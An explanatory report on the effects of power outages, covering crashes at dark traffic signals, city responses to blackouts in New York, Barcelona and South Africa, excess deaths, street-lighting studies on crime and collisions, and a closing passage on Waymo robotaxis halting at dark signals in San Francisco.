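### Crashes at dark signals in New York State

Wallace and colleagues studied crashes because New York's transportation department wanted to know which signals most needed backup power. The department gave them more than 1,000 police reports from 2003 to 2007 that listed a broken traffic control device as a contributing factor. That category also includes missing stop signs, burned-out bulbs and snow-covered signals, so the researchers read each description. They found 310 crashes that clearly involved a dark signal and another 58 at signals flashing after a power cut.

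Of the 310 crashes, 77.7 percent were right-angle collisions, in which one vehicle hits the side of another crossing its path, compared with 17.8 percent of all intersection crashes reported to the department in those years. Another 11.2 percent of the dark-signal crashes were rear-end collisions. A working signal prevents right-angle collisions by letting crossing traffic go at different times, so it makes sense that most crashes at dark signals are of this type.

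Crashes at dark signals appear unusually likely to injure people. About 69 percent of the dark-signal crashes caused at least one injury, and the state had earlier put the figure at 80 to 90 percent for 2003 and 2004. Both estimates are well above the 33 percent for an average New York crash.

The crashes were harder to predict by location, since they occurred in cities, suburbs and the countryside, and only 17 intersections had more than one. The researchers concluded that the number of crashes depended mainly on how often the power failed. July and August had about twice as many crashes as most other months, which fits the larger number of summer outages.

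Their evidence on intersection layout is less convincing. They found that 47 percent of dark-signal crashes happened at intersections with turn lanes, compared with 29 percent of all New York crashes, and inferred that turn lanes make a dark intersection more dangerous. But busy intersections with signals are more likely to have turn lanes anyway. A fairer comparison would use crashes at similar intersections with working signals.

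The count of 310 crashes is also incomplete. The team found 27 from the August 2003 blackout, mostly in New York City and on Long Island, and almost none from the rest of the state. They suspected that other reports were missing. An October 2006 snowstorm around Buffalo, which cut power to some areas for up to eight days, accounted for another 26.

The study shows what kind of crash happens at a dark signal, but not how likely a crash is. Estimating the likelihood would have required data on how many signals went dark, for how long, and how many cars passed through them.

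### California's planned shutoffs

California utilities switch off power lines in dry, windy weather to keep the lines from starting wildfires. In autumn 2019, these shutoffs were large enough for a statewide comparison. In *The association of Public Safety Power Shutoffs and motor vehicle crashes*, Harding, Tarr and colleagues (2025) expected the shutoffs to increase crashes because traffic signals and street lights would lose power.

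The researchers compared daily crash numbers in all 58 California counties from September 15 to November 30, when the state recorded 104,627 crashes. Their data covered 4,466 county-days (one county on one day). Power shutoffs affected 522 of them. The researchers adjusted for temperature, wind, rain, holidays and the day of the week, and divided the affected county-days into four groups by the size of the outage.

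In the group with the largest outages, equivalent to at least 10,563 customers without power for a full day, the crash rate per resident was 7 percent lower than on days without a shutoff (rate ratio 0.93, 95 percent confidence interval 0.88 to 0.98). The interval excludes 1, which would mean no difference, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The three groups with smaller outages showed no clear change.

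The result was less consistent when the researchers ranked outages by the share of households without power. The second-highest group had 10 percent fewer crashes, but the highest had only 5 percent fewer, with a confidence interval of 0.86 to 1.05. If power cuts themselves made roads safer, one would expect the largest cuts to have the largest effect. The researchers found no increase in crashes with either measure.

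#### Why didn't crashes increase?

The simplest explanation is that people drove less. California utilities have to warn customers before a planned shutoff, so residents could cancel trips or stay home. They also had fewer places to go because shops and workplaces had lost power. In a survey that Harding and colleagues cite, 17 to 32 percent of respondents changed their travel on the day of a shutoff. The survey had only 210 participants, all self-selected, so the true share could be quite different.

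To test this explanation, the researchers measured crashes per mile driven on freeways instead of per person, using the 41 counties with mileage data. If less driving explained the whole drop, crashes per mile should have returned to normal. The estimates barely changed, but none remained statistically significant. The test can't settle the matter because freeways don't have ordinary intersections with signals, and people might have skipped local trips without driving much less on freeways.

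Slower driving is another possibility. During a large power cut in the Netherlands in 2015, traffic sensors recorded a 40 percent fall in speed. Drivers may have been more careful, although queues also slow traffic. Lower speeds could make crashes less severe without making them less frequent. California's crash database includes all reported injury crashes but misses many that only damage property, so a shift towards minor collisions could look like a fall in crashes.

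Battery backup probably explains only part of the result, because California's 2019 shutoffs lasted 46 hours on average, far longer than most signal batteries last. Nobody has statewide figures on how many signals had batteries.

The main difficulty is that a county's crash total includes many crashes away from the dark signals, so it can fall even when crashes at those signals rise. Suppose a county normally has 100 crashes a day, five of them at signals that then lose power in a shutoff. If the shutoff doubles the crashes at those signals to ten, but people also drive less and the other 95 crashes fall by 10 percent to 85.5, the county's total is 95.5, which is 4.5 percent below normal.

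The California study therefore gives good reason to doubt that planned shutoffs cause a large rise in crashes across a county, but it doesn't show that a dark intersection is safe. The study also warns that the result may not apply to unexpected outages, when people are already on the road or at work and still have to get home.

### Is a single dark intersection more dangerous?

Harding and colleagues also cite a review of more than 26,000 crashes at Ohio intersections with signals between 1994 and 1997. Only 17 of the crash reports, about 0.07 percent, listed a dark signal as a possible cause. A 1978 survey of more than 2,500 US traffic engineers produced a similar estimate of less than 0.1 percent, and most of the engineers considered power failures a minor problem.

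Dark signals could be risky even if they account for a small share of crashes, because signals are rarely dark. If Ohio's signals were dark for six hours a year, or about 0.07 percent of the time, a 0.07 percent share of crashes would suggest roughly normal risk. If they were dark for only one hour a year, the same 17 crashes would imply about six times the normal risk. We can't tell from the Ohio figures which case is closer to the truth without a record of how long the signals were out.

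According to a 2000 press release quoted by Wallace and colleagues, battery backup had a much larger effect, cutting crashes by 90 percent at certain high-risk intersections in California. But a battery can only prevent crashes that would have happened during a power cut. Unless nearly all the crashes at those sites happened during power cuts, the figure must cover only some crashes or include the effect of something else. Sites chosen for an unusually bad record also tend to improve without any intervention.

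A case in Buffalo, New York, shows why residents worry about long repairs. In September 2026 a car damaged the signal pole at Sycamore and Jefferson, and the signal was out for about nine days. WKBW reported two crashes there during that time, each involving two vehicles. The first, on September 9, injured someone. In the second, a week later, a woman asked for an ambulance because she had hurt her arm.

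Two crashes in nine days, or about 80 a year, is no basis for an estimate. The television station reported on this intersection after residents had complained about dangerous signals, and a dark signal where nobody crashes is less likely to make the news. The outage also differed from a blackout because a crash had knocked out the signal. The rest of the street probably still had power, so drivers would have had fewer clues that the signal ahead wasn't working.

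## How do cities and residents cope with long or repeated outages?

When a city loses power for a few hours, people walk home or crowd onto buses and ferries, and volunteers direct traffic at some dark intersections. The police help, but they spend much of the first few hours on rescues. During South Africa's years of outages, residents planned around published schedules, street vendors directed traffic for tips, and companies with backup power shared it with nearby signals.

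Most accounts of these outages describe orderly crowds and helpful strangers. Death records suggest that outages also kill people at home and in hospitals, although the estimates are very uncertain.

### New York, August 14, 2003

The blackout that spread from Ohio reached New York City on a Thursday afternoon and shut off the traffic signals at all 11,600 intersections that had them. A central computer controlled the signals at about 6,000 of these intersections and the rest ran independently, but none had a backup battery. *Effects of Catastrophic Events on Transportation System Management and Operations* (DeBlasio, Regan and colleagues, 2004) reconstructed the response for the US government's Volpe Center, largely from interviews with transport managers.

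| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday, 4:11 p.m. | All traffic signals lose power, and 413 subway trains stop |
| 4:20 p.m. | The city opens its emergency operations centre, and subway crews start to evacuate passengers |
| 4:54 p.m. | Federal officials rule out terrorism |
| By 5:45 p.m. | Operators have closed the Lincoln Tunnel and three bridges to traffic entering Manhattan |
| 7:09 p.m. | Crews finish evacuating the subway |
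| About 11 p.m. | Heavy traffic in Manhattan eases |
| Friday, 9:03 p.m. | The whole city has power again |
| Sunday night | Crews finish inspecting the traffic signals |

The police had planned for an emergency in which their radios failed. Each traffic officer had an assigned intersection and was supposed to go there without waiting for orders. Most couldn't go right away because they had more urgent work. The city's emergency line received 80,000 calls, and crews made more than 800 elevator rescues. The dispatch system also failed for short periods, and some police carried messages by scooter to officers in the field.

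Even without the rescues, the police had too few people to direct traffic. They had about 2,000 traffic agents and 400 officers for traffic duty. If all 2,400 had been on shift and had each taken one intersection, they would have covered only about a fifth of the intersections.

Supervisors told the agents to stop writing tickets and direct traffic. Police academy students kept vehicles moving on the 59th Street Bridge, and contractors put up stop signs at a few key intersections. At many other intersections, residents directed traffic themselves.

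Subway crews evacuated about 400,000 people in just under three hours, with only three minor injuries. Firefighters were too busy to help, so the crews followed their own procedures, which drew on experience from the 1965 and 1977 blackouts. They used battery-powered radios to locate the trains and gave priority to those on bridges and in underwater tunnels.

But the passengers came up into streets that were already jammed. Only 16 percent of Manhattan's workers commuted by car, so most of the rest had lost their usual way home. The main bus terminal, which about 200,000 people used on a weekday, also closed because it had only enough emergency power for an evacuation.

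New Jersey's transit agency, NJ Transit, then loaded waiting passengers onto buses regardless of their destinations and took them to a stadium car park across the river, where they changed to buses for their own towns. Ferries carried more than twice their usual number of passengers. At one point, officials had to keep boats out in the harbour because the Hoboken terminal was full.

Managers had to make these decisions with very little information. The city's traffic management centre had no power for the first three hours. Most roadside cameras failed, as did more than 90 percent of the devices that measured highway speeds. Backup power was often inadequate. Some agencies could run their computers but not the air conditioning that cooled them, and one agency's portable generators were all out for servicing that day.

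On Friday, the second day of the outage, New York officials urged people to stay home, and most did. The police reported no serious traffic jams, although parts of the city still had no power. The city coped largely by suspending normal activity, which a city cannot do every week.

Nobody can say how much the volunteers helped, because the detectors that normally count vehicles were not working and no one was free to count by hand.

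### Barcelona, April 28, 2025

The blackout in Spain and Portugal produced many of the same scenes. In Barcelona, a man named Gerard was riding his electric scooter when he saw cars nearly crash at the corner of Urgell and Aragó streets. Workers gave him a reflective vest, and he started directing traffic with another volunteer whose name he didn't know. Dozens of drivers obeyed his whistle, according to the Catalan newspaper ARA's *Volunteers directing traffic, radio circles, and the Zoo evacuation* (2025).

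As in New York, elevators took up much of the emergency crews' time, and a firefighter outside a metro station told ARA that his crew was dealing with them more than anything else. Police cars and vans stood at many corners, where officers on foot answered people's questions. ARA doesn't report how many officers the city deployed or how many of them directed traffic.

The metro and railways closed, and passengers on one train walked about 200 metres along the tracks to an exit. Long queues formed at bus stops. Many people couldn't charge their phones, so they gathered around battery-powered radios in the street and passed the news to strangers.

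### Did people panic?

Many sociologists who study disasters consider mass panic rare, but news reports often use the word "panic". *Spain's 2025 blackout one year on* (Woodward, 2026) describes panic in dimly lit supermarkets as people filled trolleys with essentials. ARA reports that one Barcelona supermarket closed after selling out, and quotes a woman who wanted enough food for three days.

Stocking up is reasonable for a household that doesn't know when the shops will reopen, even though it leaves less for everyone else. Neither account describes panic in the stricter sense of people fleeing or pushing others aside out of fear.

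In New York, managers told DeBlasio and colleagues that staff, police and passengers agreed to let women, children, the elderly and the sick board buses and ferries first. Arrests and injuries were well below what officials had feared. This is better evidence than a single anecdote, but the managers were describing their own agencies' performance, and passengers who waited for hours might have given a different account.

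Even calm people can overwhelm a city if they all take to the roads at once. Hundreds of thousands of office workers sensibly decided to go home at the same time. One person interviewed for the Volpe Center study complained that New York's emergency managers had made this worse by urging everyone to leave.

### Deaths that nobody noticed at the time

New York's blackout was probably more harmful than it looked from the low number of injuries. Researchers can estimate hidden harm by calculating excess deaths, which are deaths above the number expected from past records. The review *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* cites a study that found about 90 excess deaths in the city during the blackout, an increase of 28 percent. People aged 65 to 74 were the most vulnerable.

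The researchers suggested several possible causes, including the strain of climbing stairs, slower ambulances, closed pharmacies and heat. A transport manager could not have seen most of these deaths.

Officials confirmed eight deaths from the 2025 Iberian blackout, seven in Spain and one in Portugal. Four of the eight resulted from carbon monoxide poisoning or fires, which can happen when people improvise heat, light or power (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026, *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*).

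Two teams looked for further deaths. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) used Spain's national mortality monitor. Konstantinoudis and Riou built statistical models from 15 years of death records in both countries. The ranges in brackets are 95 percent intervals.

| Estimated excess deaths | García-García and colleagues | Konstantinoudis and Riou |
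|---|---|---|
| Spain, day of the blackout | −20 (−80 to 40) | 14 (−59 to 80) |
| Spain, first three days | 147 (−35 to 330) | 167 (28 to 300) |
| Spain, first seven days | Not reported | 72 (−202 to 319) |
| Portugal, first three days | Not covered | 6 (−65 to 73) |

The two estimates for Spain's first three days are close, but only the second has an interval that excludes zero. García-García and colleagues found that 11 of the 162 days they used for comparison had a higher three-day excess, so a rise of this size can occur without a blackout.

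Over the full week, there was no longer a clear excess of deaths in Spain. Konstantinoudis and Riou suggest that some very frail people may have died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have. The longer period also includes more days when everyone had power, which makes a small effect harder to detect. Both studies counted deaths from all causes, so neither shows how many were road deaths.

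*Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations*, a study of Florida nursing homes after Hurricane Irma, gives stronger evidence that losing power harms frail people. Residents of homes that lost power had 24 percent higher odds of dying within seven days than residents of homes that didn't, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 47 percent.

### Years of load shedding in South Africa

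South Africa's national power company, Eskom, has often had too little generating capacity to meet demand, so it has rotated power cuts of two to four hours among small areas called blocks, according to a timetable. *Surviving in the dark* (Budlender, 2024) shows that this load shedding was in effect almost continuously in 2022 and 2023.

Eskom announced the severity of the outages in stages. Each stage cut demand by about 1,000 megawatts and left a typical household without power for an average of 1.5 more hours a day, so stage 2 meant three hours and stage 4 meant six. Residents could look up their block's timetable themselves or use a popular phone app, EskomSePush.

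When power cuts follow a timetable, families can cook early and commuters can avoid roads where the signals will be dark. An ordinary signal battery can also cover a cut of two to four hours if it has time to recharge before the next one.

The police also knew from the timetable where signals would fail, but they had no extra officers to send. In Ekurhuleni, a municipality east of Johannesburg, the metropolitan police said during stage 5 that they could send officers only to main roads and known bottlenecks, according to The Citizen's *Efforts are being made to intensify traffic management operations*. Drivers had to treat other intersections with failed signals as four-way stops.

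#### Informal traffic directors

The Citizen's *Load-shedding breeds informal pointsmen* reports that street vendors and homeless people were directing traffic during peak-hour outages at almost every main intersection in Fourways, a suburb in northern Johannesburg. "Pointsman" is the South African term for someone who directs traffic. Moses Maake, a street vendor, said he and his friends were giving something back to drivers who regularly tipped them for keeping the area clean and free of crime. He knew the work was risky, but said the people responsible for it weren't doing it.

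The Automobile Association acknowledged that traffic often flowed well under the informal pointsmen, but still wanted the authorities to discourage them. The pointsmen had no training or legal authority, and there would be no legal recourse if something went wrong. The association also pointed out that a driver can't ignore an untrained pointsman when everyone else is obeying him, because that would cause chaos.

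The Ekurhuleni police said that only trained traffic officials and retired police officers could direct traffic, and that it was illegal for anyone else to do so. They and the Johannesburg police warned that their cities wouldn't be liable for crashes at intersections where an unauthorised person was directing traffic. An injured driver might then be able to claim only against that person, who could be a street vendor.

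The Johannesburg police also suspected that people were vandalising some signals to keep the pointsmen in work. The Citizen's report gives no evidence for this, but there is an incentive. Unlike Gerard, who gained nothing from a longer blackout in Barcelona, someone who lives on drivers' tips loses income when the signal comes back.

### Who got backup power?

In July 2023 the telephone company Vodacom agreed to supply backup electricity to traffic signals in Johannesburg. The city's roads agency would rewire the signals so that power from Vodacom's buildings took over during load shedding. The first signals were at intersections around Vodacom's campus in Midrand, between Johannesburg and Pretoria, according to TechCentral, a technology news site. The agency said this would help 2,000 to 3,000 drivers on one of the roads at peak times.

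The city had 39 similar agreements in progress, and its transport chief said that companies, schools and charities had flooded the agency with offers. Such agreements can secure power for signals sooner than a city with little money could alone. But they are most likely to help signals near organisations with spare power, which aren't necessarily where crashes or delays are worst, and a poor neighbourhood without a corporate campus has less to offer.

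Cape Town's protection was also uneven. Since 2015, the city has used its Steenbras hydroelectric plant to reduce load shedding. The plant pumps water uphill at night and releases it through turbines by day, so the city could often cut less power than the rest of the country. This helped only the areas that bought electricity from the city, where about half of Cape Town's residents lived. Eskom supplied the other areas directly.

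The Eskom areas are generally poorer and include many of the crowded informal settlements on the edge of the city. In his research summary *Less load shedding?*, Budlender (2024) reports that about 81 percent of Cape Town's white residents lived in the protected areas, compared with 27 percent of its Black African residents. He credits the city with using a plant it already owned, but notes that the plant was probably built to serve the residents it now protected.

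### Did load shedding kill people?

Budlender, an economist at the University of Cape Town, used the city's milder power cuts to study how load shedding affects deaths. Comparing months with and without load shedding would be misleading, because the cuts tended to be worse in summer and grew more frequent over the years, and many other things follow the same pattern.

He therefore compared Cape Town with a "synthetic Cape Town", a weighted average of other South African districts. He chose the weights so that this average resembled the real city in earlier death rates, weather, age, housing and health. About half the weight went to districts in the surrounding province and 40 percent to other large cities.

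He combined three episodes, from 2015, 2018 and 2019. In each, Cape Town had 18 weeks with either the same load shedding as the rest of the country or none, then nine weeks in which its cuts were sometimes milder.

During those nine weeks, Cape Town had 5.75 fewer deaths per 10,000 residents aged 65 and over than its synthetic counterpart. A typical household in the protected areas avoided 9.92 hours without power, so the estimated effect of each hour was

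5.75 ÷ 9.92 ≈ 0.58 deaths per 10,000 older residents.

Cape Town had about 278,000 residents of that age, so each hour of outages avoided prevented an estimated 16 deaths. The policy saved households 34 hours of outages by the end of 2019, which Budlender estimates prevented 547 deaths (95 percent confidence interval: 94 to 1,002). At the same rate, the 163 hours of outages that the protected areas still had would have caused 2,623 deaths (interval: 452 to 4,805).

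#### How believable are these numbers?

Budlender assumed that without the milder cuts, deaths in Cape Town would have followed those in the synthetic city. He tested this by treating each episode as if it had begun two weeks early, and found no clear gap between the two cities' deaths until the real start. He also looked at two periods when Cape Town had almost the same load shedding as everywhere else, and found no sign that its residents coped better. Both checks support his conclusion that milder cuts prevented some deaths.

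The size of the effect is much less certain. The estimate is based on three episodes and on the assumption that the effects of each had faded within four weeks. When Budlender used the standard version of the method, without a correction for imperfect matching, the confidence interval included zero. The 2,623 figure is also valid only if every hour of outage does the same harm.

Budlender thinks the true number is more likely near the lower end of his range. The protected areas had about 202,000 older residents, so 2,623 deaths would mean that 1.3 percent of them died from less than seven days in total without power. Spain's blackout lasted about ten hours, so 167 excess deaths would be about 17 an hour for the entire country, roughly the same as Budlender's estimate for older people in part of one city. South African homes and clinics may well be more vulnerable than Spain's, but probably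 not enough to produce as many deaths per hour in a much smaller population.

The study can't show how many people died on the roads because its death records distinguish only between natural and unnatural causes. Natural deaths account for 13.5 of the 16 deaths avoided per hour, which leaves two or three for all unnatural causes, including crashes, fires and crime. Budlender considered unnatural deaths too rare and irregular to analyse separately.

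He also warns against applying the results to the years after 2019, when outages became far more frequent and households and businesses invested heavily in backup power. Backup power might have made each hour of an outage less deadly, but only for those who could afford it.

### When does improvisation work?

Directing traffic at a dark signal is unusually easy to improvise. Drivers can see that the signal has failed, so they understand why someone is standing in the road. The volunteer needs little equipment and finds out within seconds whether drivers are obeying. Once a few cars stop, the others have good reason to stop too. This is also the danger the Automobile Association described, because drivers will follow a pointsman's mistaken directions just as readily.

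Larger improvisations relied on preparation. NJ Transit already had agreements with private bus companies, and it had practised moving crowds from a single place during a harbour festival in 2000. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey obtained large generators from Baltimore and Philadelphia because one of its managers had made contacts there after the September 11, 2001 attacks. Buses and ferries could also run without the grid.

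Many agencies in the New York region were reluctant to lend one another generators and portable lights because they didn't know how long the blackout would last or when they might need the equipment themselves. On the first afternoon, the city had plenty of stranded office workers who were free to volunteer, but volunteers like these eventually have to go back to work. In Johannesburg, the people who kept directing traffic were those who could earn something from it.

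Stories about volunteers also tend to favour the successes. A reporter is more likely to interview a volunteer whom dozens of drivers obey than to visit a corner where nobody helped or where a volunteer quit after a near miss. A fairer test would compare a random sample of dark intersections with and without volunteers.

People who adapt well to short outages may still be unable to cope with longer ones. *Watts happening to work?* combined South African labour surveys with electricity data and found no sign that low levels of load shedding reduced employment or working hours, but both fell as outages became more intense. Cape Town's milder cuts raised employment and hours, though the gain in hours was meaningful only for workers in small firms.

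## What changes when street lights go out?

When the lamps fail on one street, crime there usually changes little, but it may rise on lit streets nearby. The best evidence for this comes from Chicago. In England and Wales, where councils switched off or dimmed street lights to save money and energy, researchers found no increase in night-time road collisions and no clear overall increase in crime. An experiment in New York reduced serious crime by adding very bright lights, but losing an ordinary lamp does not necessarily increase crime.

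### Chicago's broken lamps

Comparing crime on dark and lit streets would be misleading because the neighbourhoods differ in other ways. Zach Seeskin, a statistician who studied outages for Chicago's transportation department with three colleagues, found that areas with more broken lamps also had more crime, and that repairs took longer where crime was high. High-crime areas therefore account for more of the days with lights out in the data, which would make darkness appear to cause more crime than it does.

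The team instead compared crime on each block during an outage with crime on the same block just before and after it. The dates when lamps fail and crews repair them are unlikely to depend on what thieves are planning. An outage is therefore a natural experiment, an event that changes one condition much as a researcher might on purpose. The team also adjusted for the season, since crime in Chicago peaks in summer.

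On blocks with three or more lamps out, crime was 7.4 percent higher during the outage, which lasted about five days on average. Battery, or physical attacks on people, was 18.6 percent higher. But the researchers tested nine types of crime against three types of outage, and one or two of those 27 comparisons would probably look significant by chance. A single broken lamp took 11 days to repair and had no clear effect on crime.

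A later study covered 300,000 outages and also looked at the surrounding streets. Aaron Chalfin, a criminologist who worked on it, describes the results in Vital City's *50 Years of Evidence*. Crime changed little on the dark streets, but night-time crime rose on nearby ones, with the largest effects on robbery and car theft. Chalfin's essay gives no percentages for either crime, so the size of those increases is unclear from it.

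Studies of this kind often use daytime crime as a comparison, because a broken lamp doesn't affect visibility at noon. If night-time thefts on a street rise from 10 to 12 during an outage while daytime thefts rise from 10 to 11, something other than the lamp, such as warm weather, has probably raised theft at all hours. Relative to the change in daytime thefts, the night-time rise is about 9 percent instead of 20.

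The start date of an outage is harder to establish. If the city's record begins when somebody reports the fault, the street may already have been dark for days. The "before" period would then include some dark nights, and the comparison would understate the effect.

### Did people move towards the light?

Chalfin suggests that few people want to walk down a completely dark street, so they take a lit one instead, and crime moves there too. He calls this the "likely intuition", a fair description because the study counted crimes but not pedestrians. He also says researchers still don't know how lighting affects crime.

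Chalfin cites some indirect support, a study of daylight saving time that found more people outdoors at a given hour when it was light. But the study doesn't show that people choose one street over another because of light, and daylight is much brighter than a street lamp.

The explanation fits robbery better than car theft, because a car thief needs a parked car rather than a passer-by and would probably prefer an empty street. Drivers might park under working lamps, or thieves might avoid streets where they can't see what they're doing. Location data from mobile phones could show whether pedestrians change their routes during an outage, but not where drivers park.

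If people avoid dark streets, the risk to each pedestrian can rise even when the number of crimes stays the same. Suppose 1,000 people normally walk down a street each week and one of them is robbed. If the lamps fail and 500 people stay away, but there is still one robbery a week, the risk to each remaining pedestrian has doubled.

### Switching off lights in England and Wales

Steinbach, Perkins and colleagues (2015), in *The effect of reduced street lighting on road casualties and crime*, used data from 62 local authorities, many of which had tried more than one change to their street lighting. The researchers analysed night-time collisions on the affected roads from 2000 to 2013 and crime in the surrounding census areas from 2010 to 2013.

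The table combines their crime estimates with counts from *Reducing street lighting doesn't lead to more road traffic accidents or crime*, a summary by NIHR, the public body that funded the study. A rate ratio below 1 means less crime.

| Change to lighting | Authorities that tried it | Night-time collisions on those roads | Rate ratio for crime (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off all night | 5 | 1,202 | 0.11 (0.01 to 2.75) |
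| Off for part of the night | 30 | 5,670 | 0.96 (0.86 to 1.06) |
| Dimmed | 40 | 11,634 | 0.84 (0.70 to 1.02) |
| Changed to white light | 52 | 12,423 | 0.89 (0.77 to 1.03) |

None of the changes had a clear effect on crime or on the number or severity of collisions. However, the interval for the effect of switching lights off all night on crime is very wide, ranging from a near-total disappearance of crime to almost three times as much.

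The collision result applies to roads that councils had chosen to darken. Four councils in the Thames Valley, west of London, kept lights on all night at major junctions and roundabouts and wherever they thought lighting was needed to prevent crashes. If other councils were as careful, the study shows that councils could darken their safer roads without a measurable increase in collisions, but not that an unlit roundabout is safe. People may also have avoided dark roads, which could have kept collisions down even if each journey became more dangerous.

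The crime result has other weaknesses. The public police data didn't give exact locations or times of day, so a rise on one street could cancel out a fall on the next. Only 62 of 174 authorities supplied data, and Uttley, Canwell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does darkness increase the risk of certain types of crime?* that authorities expecting to find no harm may have been more willing to take part. The statistician Kevin McConway told the Science Media Centre that the study was "not a blank cheque for further turn-offs and dimmings".

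### A closer look at the Thames Valley

Some of the same researchers later obtained detailed police records for the four Thames Valley councils. In *Absence of Street Lighting May Prevent Vehicle Crime*, Tompson, Steinbach and colleagues (2022) divided the road network into 33,804 segments, each running from one intersection to the next. The councils had switched off the lights on 815 of these segments between midnight and 6 a.m. The team could follow crime on each of the 815 and on adjoining streets, by night and by day, for almost ten years.

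The clearest effect was on theft from vehicles. On streets where the lights went off at midnight, these thefts fell by 44 percent at night relative to daytime. On adjoining streets where the lighting hadn't changed, they rose by 55 percent on the same measure (95 percent interval 14 to 111 percent). Tompson and colleagues suggest that darkness may make it harder to spot something worth stealing, so thieves may have moved to better-lit streets.

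But a 55 percent rise relative to daytime doesn't mean 55 percent more thefts at night. Across the region, 64 percent of thefts from vehicles happened at night. Applying the team's separate estimates for all hours to streets that start with 100 thefts gives roughly these numbers:

| Thefts from vehicles | Night | Day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 64 | 36 | 100 |
| Streets dark after midnight | 47 | 48 | 95 |
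| Adjoining streets with unchanged lights | 63 | 23 | 86 |

On the adjoining streets, night-time thefts barely changed, while daytime thefts fell by about a third. This counts as displacement only if night-time thefts would otherwise have fallen as much as daytime ones. That is possible, but street lights can't directly explain the daytime fall, so something else may have affected these streets. The numbers are rough because they combine two statistical models, each with its own margin of error.

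The timing of the thefts is also uncertain. Police knew the exact hour of only 39 percent of the crimes in the study, and an owner who parks in the evening may not discover a theft until morning. The team counted the whole period from dusk to dawn as night, although the lights stayed on until midnight.

For the two crimes most affected in Chicago, the estimates are too imprecise to confirm or rule out a similar pattern. On streets next to a midnight switch-off, night-time robbery rose by an estimated 24 percent relative to daytime, with an interval from a 45 percent fall to a 178 percent rise. Theft of vehicles rose by an estimated 44 percent, with an interval from a 29 percent fall to a 190 percent rise.

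When the team counted the dark and adjoining streets together at all hours, total crime was 17 percent lower than expected from the regional trend. Dimming had no clear effect on total crime, though theft from vehicles rose by 16 percent across the dimmed and adjoining streets. Uttley and colleagues describe another English comparison, in which burglary and vehicle crime fell less in a district that switched its lights off than in one that kept them on, but violence fell more.

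Advice to city governments has sometimes misreported these findings. Vital City's *How to Get It Done* warns that crime moved from dimmed streets to brighter ones nearby, but Tompson and colleagues found that pattern after lights were switched off, not after dimming. Chalfin's essay says that crime rose by 13 percent on streets next to new white lights, but the study found that it fell by 13 percent. Both pieces use the English results to argue for lighting whole neighbourhoods instead of single streets. That may still be sensible, but this study supports it less than they suggest.

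### Adding light in New York

*Reducing Crime Through Environmental Design* (Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues, 2019) reports the first randomised experiment on street lighting and crime. New York's police chose 80 public housing developments with high crime, and the researchers randomly assigned half of them to receive temporary lighting towers from March to August 2016. They also randomly varied how many towers each of these developments received relative to its size.

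The simplest comparison, between developments with and without light towers, showed 12 percent less serious outdoor crime at night with towers, but this was inconclusive because the standard error was 19 percentage points. The main estimate therefore comes from comparing developments that received more added light with those that received less. By that estimate, the towers cut these crimes by 59 percent, or about two per development over six months.

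Crime within about two blocks of the developments may have increased, but the estimate was too imprecise to tell. When the researchers included that surrounding area, they estimated a 36 percent reduction, which they treat as a cautious minimum. About 11 percent of serious crimes in the developments happened outdoors at night, so a 36 percent cut in those crimes would reduce the total by only about 4 percent.

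#### Why losing light is different

Each tower produced 600,000 lumens, which Uttley and colleagues estimated was 17 to 120 times the output of the developments' existing outdoor lighting. A broken lamp removes far less light than a tower adds. Nearby windows and working lamps may also still give the street some light, so losing one lamp can change what people see much less than adding the first tower to a dark path.

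The towers were also a sign that the city was paying attention. Workers came to refuel them, and residents had helped to choose where they stood. If this deterred offenders or encouraged residents to use the paths, the benefit didn't come from better lighting alone. An outage removes the light, but people don't necessarily conclude within a few days that the city has abandoned the street.

Other studies of added lighting give this explanation some support. A review of 21 studies found 14 percent less crime where cities had improved lighting, but Uttley and colleagues note that this included daytime crime. In the studies that measured crime after dark, crime fell by only 3 percent, which was not statistically significant. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the investment itself, or from other changes in the areas that received it.

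The time people have to adjust also matters. The New York towers stayed for six months, long enough for residents to change their habits, while a Chicago block with three or more broken lamps was dark for about five days. The towers also lit paths and courtyards across whole developments, whereas a thief in Chicago could walk from a dark street to a lit one around the corner.

### Planned dimming and sudden outages

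A council planning to dim its street lights can exclude dangerous junctions, busy pavements and streets near pubs. It can keep the lights on until midnight, while more people are out, and residents can get used to the timetable. If crashes or complaints increase, it can turn the lights up again. So the English results are most useful to a council deciding where it can safely save electricity.

When a cable breaks, no one chooses which lights go out or when. The outage can darken a roundabout as easily as a quiet cul-de-sac, and it can start at dusk instead of midnight. We can't tell from the English data how such outages affect collisions. The Chicago studies covered unexpected outages but measured crime, not collisions.

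A regional power cut differs from both. In Chicago the next street usually still had light, so people and crime could move there. In a blackout the next street is dark too, the traffic signals may be out, and many people stay at home. Multiplying the effect of one broken lamp by the number of lamps that fail is therefore not a safe way to predict crime in a blackout.

### Finding the outage and the harm

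Cities often learn about broken lamps from residents. New York's transportation department has nearly 400,000 street lights and receives more than 18,000 calls a year about outages and other lighting problems. According to *How to Get It Done*, the city has no map of where its lights are or which ones are out. Some neighbourhoods complain much more than others, so the number of calls is a poor measure of how many lights are faulty.

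If pedestrians avoid a dark street, fewer people are there to report it. The street may then stay dark longer, and the city could mistake the low number of complaints for evidence that nobody minds. A networked lamp can signal its own failure automatically. Where lamps can't do this, a city could send a crew to drive through each district at night, including those where residents rarely complain.

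Repairing street lights is easier to organise than measuring the harm caused by outages. Chicago repairs full-block outages before single lamps, according to NBC Chicago's *Report Links Chicago Crime to Streetlight Outages*. This rule is sensible and doesn't depend on the number of complaints. But if a city also ranked repairs by crime on the dark block, it could miss crime that had moved to the next block.

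Suppose a street and the four streets that join it each normally have ten crimes a month. The lights on the first street then fail for a month. It still has ten crimes, while each of the others has eleven. The city would see no change on the dark street, and one extra crime on any of the others would look like ordinary variation. It would see a rise, from 50 to 54, only if it added up all five streets, and even that could be chance. It would need to combine many outages, as the Chicago researchers did, to find out whether the pattern was real.

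## Why did robotaxis stop during the San Francisco blackout?

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at dark traffic signals. Waymo had programmed them to treat a dark signal as an all-way stop, as many US states require of drivers, but they sometimes sent remote staff a request for confirmation before crossing. So many cars sent requests at once that the staff fell behind, and the cars waited in the road.

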